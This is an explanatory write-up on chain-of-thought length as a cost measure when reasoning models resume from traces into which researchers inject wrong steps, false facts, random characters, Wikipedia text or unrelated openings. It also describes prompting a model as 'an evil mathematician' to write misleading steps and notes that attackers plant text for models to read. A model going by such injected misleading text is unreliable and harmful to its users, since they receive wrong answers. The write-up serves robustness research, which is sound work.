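# Chain-of-thought length as a measure of what errors and misleading injections cost reasoning models

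## Reasoning traces, errors in them, and why length is measured

Reasoning models are language models that write out a chain of thought before they answer. If a mistake or a stray piece of text gets into that chain, the model often still reaches the correct answer, but it may write much more first. Researchers use the difference in length to measure how much extra work the disturbance caused.

In *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?*, von Recum, Girrbach and Akata (2026) describe R1-Distill-Qwen-14B working on a puzzle about a two-digit number. Putting a 5 in front of the number makes a three-digit number that is 12 less than nine times the original. (The answer is 64, since 564 is 576 − 12.) About 30% of the way through the model's reasoning, the researchers insert a false statement that nine times any two-digit number is 10 less than the same number with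 a 5 in front. The model continues with "Wait, no, that's not quite right", restates the puzzle's condition and reasons correctly from there. Across the experiment, this model usually still got the right answer after a false statement of this kind, but its reasoning was 14.8% longer on average than without interference.

### Traces and how to edit them

*Controlling Reasoning Effort in LLMs* (Raschka, 2026) defines a reasoning model as one that outputs an intermediate reasoning trace, a text that works through the task step by step, and warns against taking the word "reasoning" literally. Models learn to write "Wait, no" during training. The developers of DeepSeek-R1, an early reasoning model, rewarded it for correct final answers in the right format and did not score the trace. The model nevertheless learned to write intermediate explanations, backtrack and correct itself. As Raschka describes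 it, nothing in this training penalizes length, so there is little reason to expect models trained this way to recover from errors in few tokens.

Newer models also have effort settings, which make the same model write more or less. OpenAI offers up to seven of them, from "none" to "max", depending on the model. Trace lengths are therefore comparable only at a fixed setting.

A model writes its trace one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and each token depends on the ones before it (Jin, 2026, *Self-Orchestrating Language Models*). This holds even if someone else wrote the earlier tokens, so an experimenter who can run the model directly can cut its trace at some point, change the text and have the model carry on from there. The change is called an intervention, or an injection if it adds text from outside, and what the model writes afterwards is called the continuation. If the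 continuation ends in the correct answer, the model has recovered.

The cut usually falls between steps. Reasoning models tend to separate steps with blank lines, so von Recum and colleagues split each trace there. They picked the step nearest to a chosen fraction of the trace's length in characters, edited the text at that point, deleted everything after it and let the same model continue. Lee, Han and Kim (2026), in *Calibration-Free Early Stopping for Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via E-processes*, use the same technique without trying to mislead the model. At each blank line, they append a heading that calls for a final answer and let the model write at most 24 tokens, to see what it would have answered had it stopped there.

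The usual measure is the length change, the percentage by which the new trace, without the inserted text, is longer or shorter than the original trace of the same model on the same problem:

length change = 100 × (new trace − inserted text − original trace) / original trace

Suppose the original trace had 2,000 tokens. The experimenter keeps the first 600 and injects 30, and the model then writes 1,700 more. Excluding the injected text, the new trace has 2,300 tokens, so the length change is +15%. Including it would count text the model didn't write as the model's own work, which would matter more for a long injection. Both totals include the 600 kept tokens. After the cut, the model wrote 1,700 tokens, compared with 1,400 in the original trace, an increase of 21%.

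Errors also get into reasoning traces outside experiments. Models make mistakes, tools such as search engines return faulty results that go straight into the chain of thought, and attackers plant text for models to read.

### What an extra token costs

To produce one token, a model runs a calculation that involves its parameters, the numbers it learned in training. Each parameter takes part in roughly one multiplication and one addition. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020) gives the estimate that researchers still use in some form:

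operations per token ≈ 2N + 2 × layers × context length × width

Here N is the number of parameters, excluding those that convert tokens into vectors, and the width is the size of the vector the model uses to represent each token. The term after 2N is the computation needed for attention, which lets the model use earlier text. It grows with the context, which is all the text available to the model as it runs.

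Three of the models that von Recum and colleagues tested have 32 billion parameters. A model of that size uses about 2 × 32 billion, or 6.4 × 10^10, operations per token, not counting attention. If an error makes the model write 4,000 extra tokens, it uses about 2.6 × 10^14 more operations.

The computation that attention adds for each token depends on the token's position in the trace. Lee and colleagues calculate it as 4 × layers × attention width × L for a token at position L. (For a token halfway through the context, this gives the same figure as the 2020 formula if the two widths are equal.) With 64 layers and an attention width of 5,120, plausible values for a model of this size, attention adds 1.3 × 10^10 operations for a token at position 10,000, an increase of about a fifth. At position 3,000 the increase is about 6%. Extra tokens late in a long trace therefore take somewhat more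 computation than the same number early on, though the difference is modest at these lengths. Lee and colleagues also compared the two ways of counting. Their repeated requests for a provisional answer added between 0.45 and 0.85 times the original trace's tokens, and between 0.43 and 0.83 times its operations.

Token counts are harder to compare across models. A mixture-of-experts model uses only some of its parameters for each token, and the formula counts only those. Qwen3-30B-A3B has 30 billion parameters but uses about 3 billion per token, so generating 4,000 tokens takes about 2.4 × 10^13 operations, roughly a tenth of the figure for the 32-billion-parameter model above. Measuring the percentage change from the same model's earlier trace avoids this problem.

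Waiting time is calculated differently. *Inference economics of language models* (Erdil, 2025) starts from a simple case, one chip and a short context, in which the time per token is either the time the chip needs to read all the parameters from memory or the time it needs for the arithmetic, whichever is longer. At two bytes per parameter, the 32-billion-parameter model takes up 64 gigabytes. A chip that reads 3 trillion bytes a second needs about 21 milliseconds to read them all, and it must do so for every token, so 4,000 extra tokens add about 85 seconds. Providers can shorten the wait by spreading the model over several chips, and they can lower the price by serving many users with each reading of the parameters. But ordinary generation still produces one token at a time, so the wait grows with the length of the trace. Memory use also grows because, as Jin notes, the model stores intermediate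 results for every token it has written.

In 2024, according to figures Erdil cites, the fastest provider using standard chips ran Llama 3 70B at about 150 tokens a second and charged 90 cents per million tokens. At those rates, 4,000 extra tokens take 27 more seconds and cost about a third of a cent. A service that answered a million questions a day, each with that much extra reasoning, would pay an extra $3,600 a day.

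OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all charge users for the full reasoning, even when they cannot read it. In a sample response from Anthropic's *Steering thinking*, 312 of the 348 output tokens are reasoning.

### The case for measuring length

Two models could each recover from an injected error on 99 out of 100 problems, but with very different amounts of reasoning. One might identify the error and move on after 50 tokens, while the other discards its work and redoes the whole problem, using 4,000. Their accuracy would be identical, but the error would add far more expense and delay for the second model's users.

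Von Recum and colleagues deliberately created a similar situation. They used only problems that every model in their study had already solved, so that any failure would be due to the intervention. Most models still solved nearly all of the problems after the intervention. They write, "Robust final-answer accuracy can conceal significant computational overhead during recovery."

Accuracy is also a coarse measure near its ceiling, because each run either succeeds or fails and failures are rare. By the standard formula (5% significance, 80% power), telling a recovery rate of 99% from one of 98% takes about 2,300 runs per model. But length can be measured on every run, including the successful ones. Comparing it with the length of the same model's original trace on the same problem also removes much of the variation caused by differences in problem difficulty. Length still varies from run to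 run because models choose their tokens partly at random, so a single continuation is weak evidence here too.

Length is cheap to record as well, and it needs no judge. Compare what it took to measure doubt, the "Wait" and "let me check" with which models question the preceding reasoning. For that, von Recum and colleagues had a language model label the sentences after each intervention. To find out whether the labels were any good, they then compared them with the majority view of four human annotators on 400 sentences. (Agreement was high, with a Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance, of 0.87.)

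Another approach is to ask a model to find the error in a piece of reasoning, as the benchmark BIG-Bench Mistake does. Results vary greatly by task. The reasoning model QwQ-32B found the first wrong step in 94.6% of cases on tracking shuffled objects, but in only 53.2% on sorting words. Such a test needs examples in which someone has already marked the first error. It also measures whether a model can find a mistake when asked to, not how much an unannounced mistake in the middle of a solution hinders the model.

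With closed models, researchers may have no alternative to measuring length. OpenAI hides the reasoning text but reports the exact number of reasoning tokens with each response, from a few hundred to tens of thousands. Google returns summaries and a token count. According to *Thinking*, Anthropic's developer guide, users receive either a summary or no reasoning text. The summary's length doesn't indicate the length of the full reasoning, but Anthropic reports the full token count separately.

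Under the same guide, users may not edit the reasoning they send back in the latest message, and Claude models from version 4.6 on reject answer openings written by the user. Outsiders therefore cannot run the two-digit-number experiment on these models. They can put misleading text in the prompt and track the count, but to edit the trace itself they need open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download.

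Length also matters because it can reduce accuracy. Users set a limit on how many tokens a model may generate, and the reasoning counts towards it. If the trace reaches the limit, OpenAI returns an incomplete response, sometimes with no visible text, and still charges for the tokens. A model that needs 4,000 tokens to repair an error may fail if only 3,000 are left. OpenAI advises developers to reserve at least 25,000 tokens for reasoning and output when they start experimenting with its models.

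### What the evidence has to answer

All this makes length worth recording. Whether it measures the cost of an error is a separate matter, and it depends on three questions.

A model that resumes from a cut after an inserted error might write more because the inserted text is someone else's, rather than because it is wrong. In the two-digit-number problem, von Recum and colleagues also inserted a correct step that another model had written. R1-Distill-Qwen-14B again began with "Wait", tested the step on the number 23, found that it held and went on. It wrote those tokens in response to foreign text that contained no error. Separating the two effects requires control runs that continue from the same point with no change or a harmless one.

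The model may use the extra length to repair the error, to follow the false lead for a while, or to go on checking long after it has settled on an answer. Lee and colleagues observe that even undisturbed models keep writing on some problems after their answer has effectively stabilized, and on others use up their whole budget without useful progress. A total count includes all of this along with the actual correction, and it misses any work the model does without writing it down.

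If two models both recover every time, the one with the shorter recovery is better. But when models don't always recover, ranking them by length change alone can put a less robust model first. A model that fails to detect a false statement may add no tokens and give a wrong answer, while a model that checks the statement may write far more and answer correctly.

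## The main experiment: seven kinds of edit to a model's own reasoning

The two-digit-number puzzle comes from an experiment that von Recum and colleagues published at ICLR 2026, a machine-learning conference. They made seven kinds of edit to the traces of nine open-weight models and collected about 2.9 million continuations. Depending on the edit, the models' average trace length ranged from 62% shorter than the original to 665% longer.

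### Finding errors on request

Before editing any traces, the researchers checked whether reasoning models can find errors at all. Earlier language models were poor at it. Tyen, Mansoor and colleagues (2023), in *LLMs cannot find reasoning errors, but can correct them*, collected 2,186 step-by-step solutions that the model PaLM 2 had written for five kinds of task, including sorting words, multi-step arithmetic and keeping track of shuffled objects. For four of the tasks, people without special expertise marked the first wrong step in each solution, and they almost always agreed. For the fifth, completing sequences of brackets, a program did most of the marking. GPT-4, the best model tested, identified the right step, or correctly reported that there was none, in only 53% of cases. Models were much better at correcting an error when given its location.

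Von Recum and colleagues ran reasoning models on this collection, BIG-Bench Mistake. QwQ-32B scored 90.3% on multi-step arithmetic, where GPT-4 had scored 44.0%, and 66.7% on brackets, where GPT-4 had scored 17.1%. OpenAI's o3 scored between 82.7% and 92.0% on four of the tasks and 64.3% on word sorting, the best result for that task. Small models did much worse. R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B scored 55.3% on arithmetic and 7.3% on logical deduction.

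The comparison with GPT-4 somewhat favors the reasoning models, because the GPT-4 figures come from the simplest prompt that Tyen and colleagues used, in which GPT-4 read the whole solution and had to name the wrong step immediately. When they had it reason about each step separately, it scored 90.7% on shuffled objects, close to the best reasoning models. But the same prompt lowered its score on logical deduction from 40.7% to 10.3%, which they attribute to a model having more chances to raise a false alarm when it checks every step. With the best of three prompts for each task, GPT-4 matches QwQ-32B on logical deduction but remains far behind on arithmetic. Some of the reasoning models' lead therefore comes from being able to write before they answer.

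### Models and problems

The nine models in the main experiment have between 1.5 and 32 billion parameters. Five are R1-Distill models, which are Qwen and Llama models trained on reasoning traces from the larger DeepSeek-R1. The others are Llama-Nemotron-8B, Phi-4-Reasoning-Plus (14 billion parameters), EXAONE-Deep-32B and QwQ-32B.

For the mathematics problems, von Recum and colleagues started with about 150,000 competition problems and kept 2,360 whose answers a program could read as a number. They then kept only problems that DeepSeek-R1 and all nine models had solved, which left 600. The 20 most common answers made up 53% of responses, so they allowed at most 20 problems with the same answer to prevent models from scoring well by guessing. They also discarded unfinished traces and the longest 2%. They selected 231 science problems from two collections of exam and textbook questions in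 the same way, along with 326 logic problems, some of them again about brackets and shuffled objects. The experiment therefore excludes hard problems and problems that only the stronger models can solve.

They cut each trace at about 10, 30, 50, 70 and 90% of its length and made each of the seven edits at each cut, which gives 35 edited traces per problem and model. They sampled eight continuations from each edited trace, for a total of 2.9 million continuations across 1,157 problems and nine models.

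### The seven edits

At the 30% cut in the two-digit-number puzzle, R1-Distill-Qwen-14B had restated the problem and was considering whether to write the unknown number as 10a + b. The researchers edited the trace at that point in these ways:

| Edit | What the researchers did | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Correct step | Added one step written by another model | The three-digit number is 500 + 10a + b |
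| Paraphrase | Had another model reword the whole trace up to the cut | The same opening in more formal language, with the number now called N |
| Random characters | Scattered characters through the last step until they made up a third of it | A garbled sentence about writing a 5 in front of the number |
| Wikipedia text | Replaced the last step with a random paragraph | The US government's power to end slavery before 1865 |
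| Wrong step | Added a plausible but incorrect step | 500 plus the number is 12 less than nine times the number |
| False fact | Added an invented mathematical statement | Nine times any two-digit number is 10 less than the same number with a 5 in front |
| Unrelated opening | Replaced the last step with the start of reasoning about something else | How bias gets into machine-learning models |

Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, a non-reasoning model, wrote all the text except the Wikipedia paragraphs and the random characters. For the wrong steps and false facts, the prompt described it as "an evil mathematician" and asked for something plausible but wrong.

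It didn't always comply. The supposedly wrong step in the table is correct, since it only restates the puzzle's condition (500 + 64 = 9 × 64 − 12). The researchers print no other wrong step for the puzzle, so it is hard to tell how common such failures were. Each such failure makes wrong steps look less harmful than they are.

The researchers checked the paraphrases more closely. They compared 100 with the originals by hand and used GPT-5.1 to compare 100 from each subject. GPT-5.1 rated the reasoning as equivalent in 93% of the mathematics traces, 98% of the science traces and 92% of the logic traces. In the rest, some detail had changed or disappeared, so lost content may account for a small part of any harm from paraphrasing.

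### Measuring accuracy and length

The main measure of accuracy is majority robustness, the share of problems on which at least five of the eight continuations reach the correct answer. This measure is forgiving, because if every continuation has an 85% chance of success, at least five of the eight will succeed about 98% of the time, while all eight will succeed only 27% of the time. Von Recum and colleagues also report the share of single continuations that were correct, which reflects occasional failures better.

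For length, they use the length change, which excludes the inserted text. If P is the length of the kept prefix, C the length of the continuation and L the length of the original trace, then

length change = 100 × (P + C − L) / L

Suppose the original trace had 3,000 tokens and the cut is at 70%, so the prefix has 2,100 tokens and the model originally wrote 900 more. This time it writes 1,344 more. The length change is 100 × (2,100 + 1,344 − 3,000) / 3,000, or +14.8%, which is the average for R1-Distill-Qwen-14B after a false fact. The continuation is 49% longer than the part it replaced. If the cut were at 10%, the same length change would mean a continuation of 3,144 tokens instead of 2,700, which is 16% longer.

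The formula also limits how much a trace can shrink. Even if the model stops writing immediately, the trace still includes the prefix, so the length change can't go below −90% at the 10% cut or −10% at the 90% cut. The lowest possible average over the five cuts is −50%, which matters for the paraphrase results below.

The researchers don't specify whether they counted tokens or characters. The choice should make little difference to a percentage change between two traces by the same model.

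### How often the models recovered

Most models recovered on nearly all problems after most edits, as measured by majority robustness. The table shows a stricter measure, the percentage of individual continuations that were correct, for mathematics problems with the edit at the 10% cut.

| Model | Correct step | Paraphrase | Random characters | Wikipedia text | Wrong step | False fact | Unrelated opening |
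|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 85.1 | 79.1 | 80.2 | 73.0 | 81.6 | 82.9 | 82.5 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 97.4 | 86.3 | 89.0 | 93.2 | 96.8 | 98.4 | 94.9 |
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 93.3 | 77.9 | 94.1 | 93.3 | 91.7 | 94.5 | 90.5 |
| Llama-Nemotron-8B | 99.3 | 80.4 | 87.7 | 97.1 | 99.1 | 99.1 | 84.0 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 99.0 | 81.3 | 98.8 | 98.0 | 98.8 | 99.0 | 91.8 |
| Phi-4-Reasoning-Plus | 91.9 | 91.3 | 90.7 | 89.3 | 93.8 | 93.3 | 92.9 |
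| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 98.8 | 83.2 | 98.3 | 94.4 | 97.5 | 98.6 | 94.1 |
| EXAONE-Deep-32B | 99.6 | 99.5 | 99.6 | 93.2 | 99.3 | 99.3 | 48.7 |
| QwQ-32B | 99.4 | 99.1 | 98.5 | 84.7 | 99.4 | 99.6 | 96.6 |

False statements reduced accuracy very little. R1-Distill-Qwen-14B was right 98.8% of the time after a wrong step and 99.0% of the time after a correct one. Even for the 1.5B model, the weakest of the nine, the difference was 3.5 percentage points, so most of its failures would apparently have happened without the error.

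Later edits usually did less harm. After a wrong step, the 1.5B model's accuracy was 81.6% at the 10% cut and 93.3% at the 90% cut. By the 90% cut, a trace often contains most of the solution, so the model has less left to get wrong.

The pattern was similar in the other subjects. On logic problems, the 1.5B model was right only 56.9% of the time after an early wrong step, compared with 98.4% for R1-Distill-Qwen-14B. Science scores were lower for all nine models, even after a correct step. At the 10% cut, R1-Distill-Qwen-14B scored 90.9% in science after both correct and wrong steps.

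The serious failures came from text that had nothing to do with the problem. EXAONE-Deep-32B almost never failed after a false statement, but after an unrelated opening early in its reasoning, it solved fewer than half of the mathematics problems and only 41% of the logic problems, despite its size. These openings begin like a new trace ("Okay, so I need to"), so the model may have taken up the new topic and not returned to the problem. QwQ-32B had trouble with Wikipedia text on mathematics problems, and in this case later edits were worse, with accuracy falling from 84.7% at the 10% cut to 76.5% at the 90% cut.

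Paraphrasing, which was supposed to be harmless, lowered many models' accuracy more than any false statement did. R1-Distill-Qwen-14B lost almost 18 percentage points compared with its score after a correct step. But the researchers' conclusion that reasoning models are sensitive to style is too broad, since EXAONE-Deep-32B, QwQ-32B and Phi-4-Reasoning-Plus lost less than one point each on these problems. On logic problems, the 1.5B model even scored higher after an early paraphrase (72.8%) than after a correct step (64.6%).

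A model can also recover from an error without finding it if it works the problem out again, although that takes more tokens. R1-Distill-Qwen-14B located the first error in only 30.1% of the logical-deduction solutions in BIG-Bench Mistake. But on the logic problems in the main experiment, some of which were of the same type, it reached the right answer about 98% of the time after an early wrong step.

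### How much longer the traces became

Length varied much more than accuracy. This table gives the average length change in percent, over all five cuts.

| Model | Correct step | Paraphrase | Random characters | Wikipedia text | Wrong step | False fact | Unrelated opening |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | +14 | −37 | +111 | +665 | +32 | +66 | +146 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 0 | −60 | +34 | +124 | +9 | +15 | +21 |
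| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | +5 | −61 | +18 | +57 | +20 | +21 | +32 |
| Llama-Nemotron-8B | +9 | +238 | +78 | +158 | +18 | +21 | +74 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | +1 | −62 | +6 | +54 | +10 | +15 | +22 |
| Phi-4-Reasoning-Plus | +404 | +331 | +502 | +625 | +390 | +392 | +441 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | +5 | −35 | +10 | +159 | +14 | +20 | +30 |
| EXAONE-Deep-32B | +6 | −22 | +7 | +53 | +9 | +11 | +61 |
| QwQ-32B | +8 | −44 | +6 | +167 | +16 | +18 | +35 |

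In every model except Phi-4-Reasoning-Plus, a wrong step made traces 9 to 32% longer, a false fact made them 11 to 66% longer, and a correct step made them 0 to 14% longer. Phi-4-Reasoning-Plus's traces grew at least fourfold with every kind of edit.

Wikipedia text lengthened the reasoning far more, by at least 53% in every model. For QwQ-32B, it added ten times as much as a wrong step. This is surprising, because the paragraph contains nothing to refute. In the two-digit-number puzzle, R1-Distill-Qwen-14B immediately identified the paragraph as being about slavery and the Civil War, and went back to its problem. Von Recum and colleagues offer no detailed explanation. The paragraph replaces one of the model's own steps, which the model may have to redo, but one step can hardly account for an increase of 167%. The averages also don't show whether most traces grew or a few became very long.

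The researchers name random characters and Wikipedia text as the edits that inflate length most, but their own figures show that random characters added less than a false fact did in five of the nine models. The step is also more readable than they intended, since only a third of its characters are random. In the printed example, a patient reader can still make out "If I write a 5 in front of the two-digit number", and the larger models probably can too.

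Larger models' traces grew less after an edit, but only up to a point. Among the R1-Distill-Qwen models, inserting a false fact lengthened the 1.5B model's traces by 66% and the 7B model's by 15%. The increase was no smaller for the 14B and 32B models. Inserting Wikipedia text lengthened the 32B model's traces by almost three times as much as the 14B model's.

Late errors lengthened traces more than early ones, although early errors harmed accuracy more. Averaged over all nine models, a wrong step added 41% at the 10% cut and 68% at the 90% cut, and a false fact added 45% and 75%. Only a tenth of the original trace remained at the 90% cut, so an increase of 68% means the models wrote a continuation about 78% as long as the whole original trace, although Phi-4-Reasoning-Plus inflates this average. The position of Wikipedia text hardly mattered, with increases between 218% and 239%.

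Paraphrasing shortened traces in seven of the nine models, by averages of 22 to 62%. Three of these models had average drops of more than 50%, which would be impossible if the reworded prefix counted at its original length. Either the paraphrases were much shorter than the text they replaced, or the researchers subtracted them from the total as inserted text. If the researchers subtracted them, a model that continued exactly as before would show an average change of −50%. Only the three models near −60% would then have written shorter continuations, and the other four would have written longer ones.

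The 10% cut provides better evidence because the reworded part is so small. The researchers report that an early paraphrase shortened traces by 59 to 61% in four of five models. Removing the prefix could explain only about 10 percentage points of that reduction, so these models did finish sooner.

### Doubt as an explanation

In the edited traces, the researchers noticed that models often questioned the text immediately after the edit. Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct labelled doubt in the 20 sentences after each edit by checking them for signs of an error or something irrelevant in the earlier reasoning. In undisturbed traces, it labelled 15.3% of sentences as doubtful.

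Doubt rose sharply after every edit except paraphrasing. It rose least after a correct step and more after noise or false statements, then returned to normal within about five sentences. Traces that ended in a correct answer contained slightly more doubt than those that failed. Paraphrasing lowered doubt. Only 6.8% of the sentences in the reworded text expressed it, and only 7.6% of the sentences the models wrote afterward did.

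Von Recum and colleagues conclude that doubt is an important part of how models recover. Each token depends on the text before it, so a model that has written "Wait, no" tends to check its work next. A paraphrase removes the hesitation from the trace, and the model continues in the same confident style, checks less, finishes sooner and makes more mistakes. This would explain why a paraphrase that adds no errors does more damage to many models than a false statement, which prompts a check.

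To find out what kinds of sentences had been labelled doubtful, they grouped 100,000 of them by similarity. The largest group, with 1,105 sentences, was abrupt rejections such as "Wait, no." In the next largest, with 978, the model redirected itself to the problem. In others, it asked whether something was correct or noted that it belonged to a different topic. But two of the ten largest groups were ordinary mathematics, for example about greatest common divisors, and expressed no doubt.

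The classifier's validation points to the same weakness. Of the 400 test sentences, 200 were variations a GPT model wrote on ten doubtful sentences from the traces. The other 200 were ordinary sentences from traces, left after the researchers removed any doubtful ones. This is an easier test than real traces, where many sentences are ambiguous. The classifier missed only one doubtful sentence, but it labelled 24 of the 200 ordinary ones as doubtful. If it also mislabelled 12% of ordinary sentences elsewhere, most of the 15.3% baseline would be false alarms, and only about 4% of the sentences in undisturbed traces would express real doubt.

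The sharp rise after an edit is too large for this to explain, but the fall after paraphrasing is less certain. The classifier flagged only 6.8% of the reworded sentences, so it must have raised fewer false alarms there. Part of the apparent loss of doubt may therefore come from the change in wording.

Doubt doesn't directly account for most of the extra length either. Five sentences of doubt, at 20 tokens each, come to 100 tokens. If a 3,000-token trace grows by 14.8%, it gains 444 tokens. Most of the added text must therefore come later, after the model stops openly questioning the edit.

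The researchers also tested whether the edits could be detected inside the models. They recorded each model's activations at the last token before it resumed writing, and trained simple classifiers on them to distinguish edited reasoning from unedited reasoning. For paraphrases, the classifiers reached 99.6% accuracy in the later layers, higher than for most other edits. The models evidently represent the reworded text differently from their own, but they may not use that difference, since a classifier can pick up information that doesn't affect what the model writes next.

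### Adding "Wait"

If doubt helps models recover, adding it should improve accuracy. Von Recum and colleagues repeated the experiment on the logic problems, placing the word "Wait" directly after each edit.

The effect was largest after unrelated openings. Majority robustness rose by an average of 20.5 percentage points at the 10% cut and by 7 to 11 points at later cuts. EXAONE-Deep-32B, which had been the least robust to these openings, gained 10.9 points at the 10% cut, averaged over all seven edits. The gain was at most about one point after wrong steps and false facts, where the larger models had little room to improve and tended to write "Wait" anyway.

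This is better evidence for the role of doubt than the sentence counts, because the researchers changed the amount of doubt directly and accuracy changed with it. It fits the idea that a model can get lost in an unrelated topic when no word interrupts it. The support is weaker for paraphrasing, where "Wait" raised majority robustness by 3 points at the 10% cut and by less than one point from the 70% cut onwards. One word may not be enough to restore the checking that the paraphrase removed throughout the prefix, or paraphrasing may do harm in some other way. The researchers report the effect on accuracy but not on length, so we don't know how much the extra check lengthens the reasoning.

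### Repeated errors and swapped models

Reasoning in real use may contain more than one error. On the logic problems, the researchers inserted up to five wrong steps, starting at the 30% cut, and let the model write one paragraph after each one.

| Model | Accuracy after one wrong step (%) | After three | After five |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 63.4 | 48.4 | 45.6 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 94.2 | 89.4 | 84.9 |
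| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 95.0 | 91.5 | 88.1 |
| Llama-Nemotron-8B | 96.8 | 92.1 | 91.4 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 98.4 | 94.3 | 93.4 |
| Phi-4-Reasoning-Plus | 95.9 | 97.6 | 98.2 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 98.9 | 96.9 | 94.7 |
| EXAONE-Deep-32B | 99.8 | 98.8 | 99.1 |
| QwQ-32B | 99.8 | 99.3 | 99.1 |

Repeating the error barely affected EXAONE-Deep-32B and QwQ-32B, and Phi-4-Reasoning-Plus improved slightly. The other models got worse, which made small differences easier to see. R1-Distill-Qwen-14B and QwQ-32B were 1.4 percentage points apart after one wrong step and 5.7 points apart after five. Repeating the error is therefore another way to separate models that all score close to 100% after a single error, though the researchers again give no chain-of-thought lengths.

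In a last test, they made the edit at the 30% cut and had a different model take over, to see whether recovery depends on the model that wrote the trace or the one that continues it. It depended mostly on the model that continued it. When QwQ-32B continued traces that the 1.5B model had started, majority robustness was 97.1%, compared with 99.3% on its own traces. When the 1.5B model continued QwQ-32B's traces, it reached 67.1%, only slightly above the 65.3% on its own.

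In these swaps, QwQ-32B recovered almost every time, even though it had written none of the text before the continuation. This result is more favourable than that of a 2025 experiment by Yang and colleagues, which, as von Recum and colleagues acknowledge, found that reasoning models struggle when the beginning of their trace is misleading.

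## What the length figures show against controls and accuracy

Von Recum and colleagues report how much each edit lengthened each model's traces, but not how long the traces would have become without an edit. They also report length separately from accuracy. The simple calculations below, which are not the researchers' own, use their published tables to fill some of these gaps.

### One model's effect on the averages

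A correct step written by another model lengthened traces by an average of 50% across all nine models. Most of that increase comes from Phi-4-Reasoning-Plus, whose traces grew by 404%. The average for the other eight models is 6%. This table shows how much Phi-4-Reasoning-Plus affects the other averages (length change in percent).

| Edit | Mean of nine models | Mean without Phi-4-Reasoning-Plus | Median of nine models |
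|---|---|---|---|
| Correct step | +50 | +6 | +6 |
| Paraphrase | +28 | −10 | −37 |
| Random characters | +86 | +34 | +18 |
| Wikipedia text | +229 | +180 | +158 |
| Wrong step | +58 | +16 | +16 |
| False fact | +64 | +23 | +20 |
| Unrelated opening | +96 | +53 | +35 |

For paraphrasing, the mean change in trace length is +28%, although traces became shorter in seven of the nine models. Llama-Nemotron-8B is a second outlier here, at +238%. Without the two outliers, the mean is −46%.

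The researchers also give the figures for each position in the trace only as averages over all nine models. Phi-4-Reasoning-Plus accounts for 43 of the 58 percentage points that a wrong step adds on average, so the rise from 41% at the 10% cut to 68% at the 90% cut could come largely from this model.

The researchers don't explain the outlier. Its traces grew at least fourfold after every edit, including the harmless ones, so the cause probably has more to do with how the model resumes a trace than with the inserted text. It also made more mistakes than expected, getting 6% of the mathematics answers wrong after a correct step at the 90% cut, while even the 1.5B model got 4% wrong.

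One possible cause is the sampling temperature, which controls how often a model picks less likely tokens. Microsoft instructs users to set it to 0.8 in the model's information card, *Phi 4 reasoning plus*. Von Recum and colleagues used 0.6 for all nine models. A lower temperature can make a model repeat itself, which would lengthen its traces, but they report no run at 0.8 to test this.

Taking the median of nine models limits the influence of one outlier model, but not of a few outlier traces, because each model's figure is a mean over thousands of continuations. QwQ-32B's 167% increase after Wikipedia text could mean that every trace became 2.7 times as long, or that nine in ten grew by 10% and the rest became about 17 times as long. In the second case, most users would notice nothing and a few would wait a very long time.

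### What would have happened without an edit

To measure an edit's effect, an experimenter needs a control run, a fresh continuation from the same point with nothing changed. For example, in *Inject a Turn, Not a Token* (2026), the researchers took failed attempts by Qwen3-4B at problems from AIME 2026, a mathematics competition, and cut each trace at ten evenly spaced points. From each point they sampled 16 continuations without adding any text. In the traces they show, the model often succeeded from early cuts, but its success rate then dropped sharply and stayed low. The text before the cut affects the outcome, so the control and edited runs must share that text.

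Von Recum and colleagues report no such run. They compare new traces with the original ones, but they had kept only correct originals and dropped the longest 2%, so any new trace could look longer by comparison.

Suppose a model solves a problem in 95% of attempts, using an average of 3,000 tokens when it succeeds and 9,000 when it fails. A new attempt then takes an average of 0.95 × 3,000 + 0.05 × 9,000 = 3,300 tokens, which is 10% more than the average successful attempt, even though nobody has edited anything. Discarding long traces from the originals but not from the continuations has a similar effect. If the longest 2% are five times as long as the rest on average, the continuations look 8% longer.

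Averaging percentage changes also biases the result upward. A model might write 2,000 tokens in half of its attempts at a problem and 4,000 in the other half. If an experimenter compares one random attempt with another, the second is twice as long a quarter of the time (+100%), half as long a quarter of the time (−50%) and otherwise the same length. The average change is +12.5%, but the median is zero. This bias is largest for early cuts, because the two traces share little text.

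There may also be a difference in settings. The researchers list a temperature for the continuations, but none for the original traces.

These effects seem to be small for most of the models. After a correct step, the traces of R1-Distill-Qwen-7B didn't grow on average, and those of R1-Distill-Qwen-14B grew by only 1%. If resampling alone added 10%, the correct step would have to shorten the traces by almost exactly as much in both models. This is possible, since a correct step does some of the model's work, but it would be quite a coincidence.

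Studies of this kind commonly select correct traces. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) also edits only reasoning that had led to a correct answer. This selection keeps the model's ordinary failures out of the results but makes recovery easier.

In *Reliable Chain-of-Thought via Prefix Consistency* (2026), researchers had a model rewrite the last quarter of its own solutions. When the original answer was correct, the model often repeated the same core reasoning and answer. When the original reasoning was flawed, it usually continued with similar flawed reasoning. An experiment that starts from correct traces therefore inserts errors into text that already points towards the right answer. Errors that models make on their own may be harder to repair and could add a quite different number of tokens.

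Some experiments compare accuracy, but not length, with an undisturbed baseline. In *How Well Can Reasoning Models Identify and Recover from Unhelpful Thoughts?* (2025), Yang and colleagues measure performance with and without the injected thought and treat the gap as the failure to recover. *Language Models can perform Single-Utterance Self-Correction of Perturbed Reasoning* (2025) gives the success rate after an error as a percentage of the rate without one. It also separates openings written by the tested model from those written by other models.

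### A correct step as a rough control

The closest thing to a control in the main experiment is a correct step written by another model, the same one that wrote the wrong steps. Subtracting the length change after the correct step from the length change after the wrong step removes effects common to both, such as resampling, selection and the presence of text from another model.

| Model | Wrong step minus correct step (percentage points) | False fact minus correct step |
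|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 18 | 52 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 9 | 15 |
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 15 | 17 |
| Llama-Nemotron-8B | 9 | 11 |
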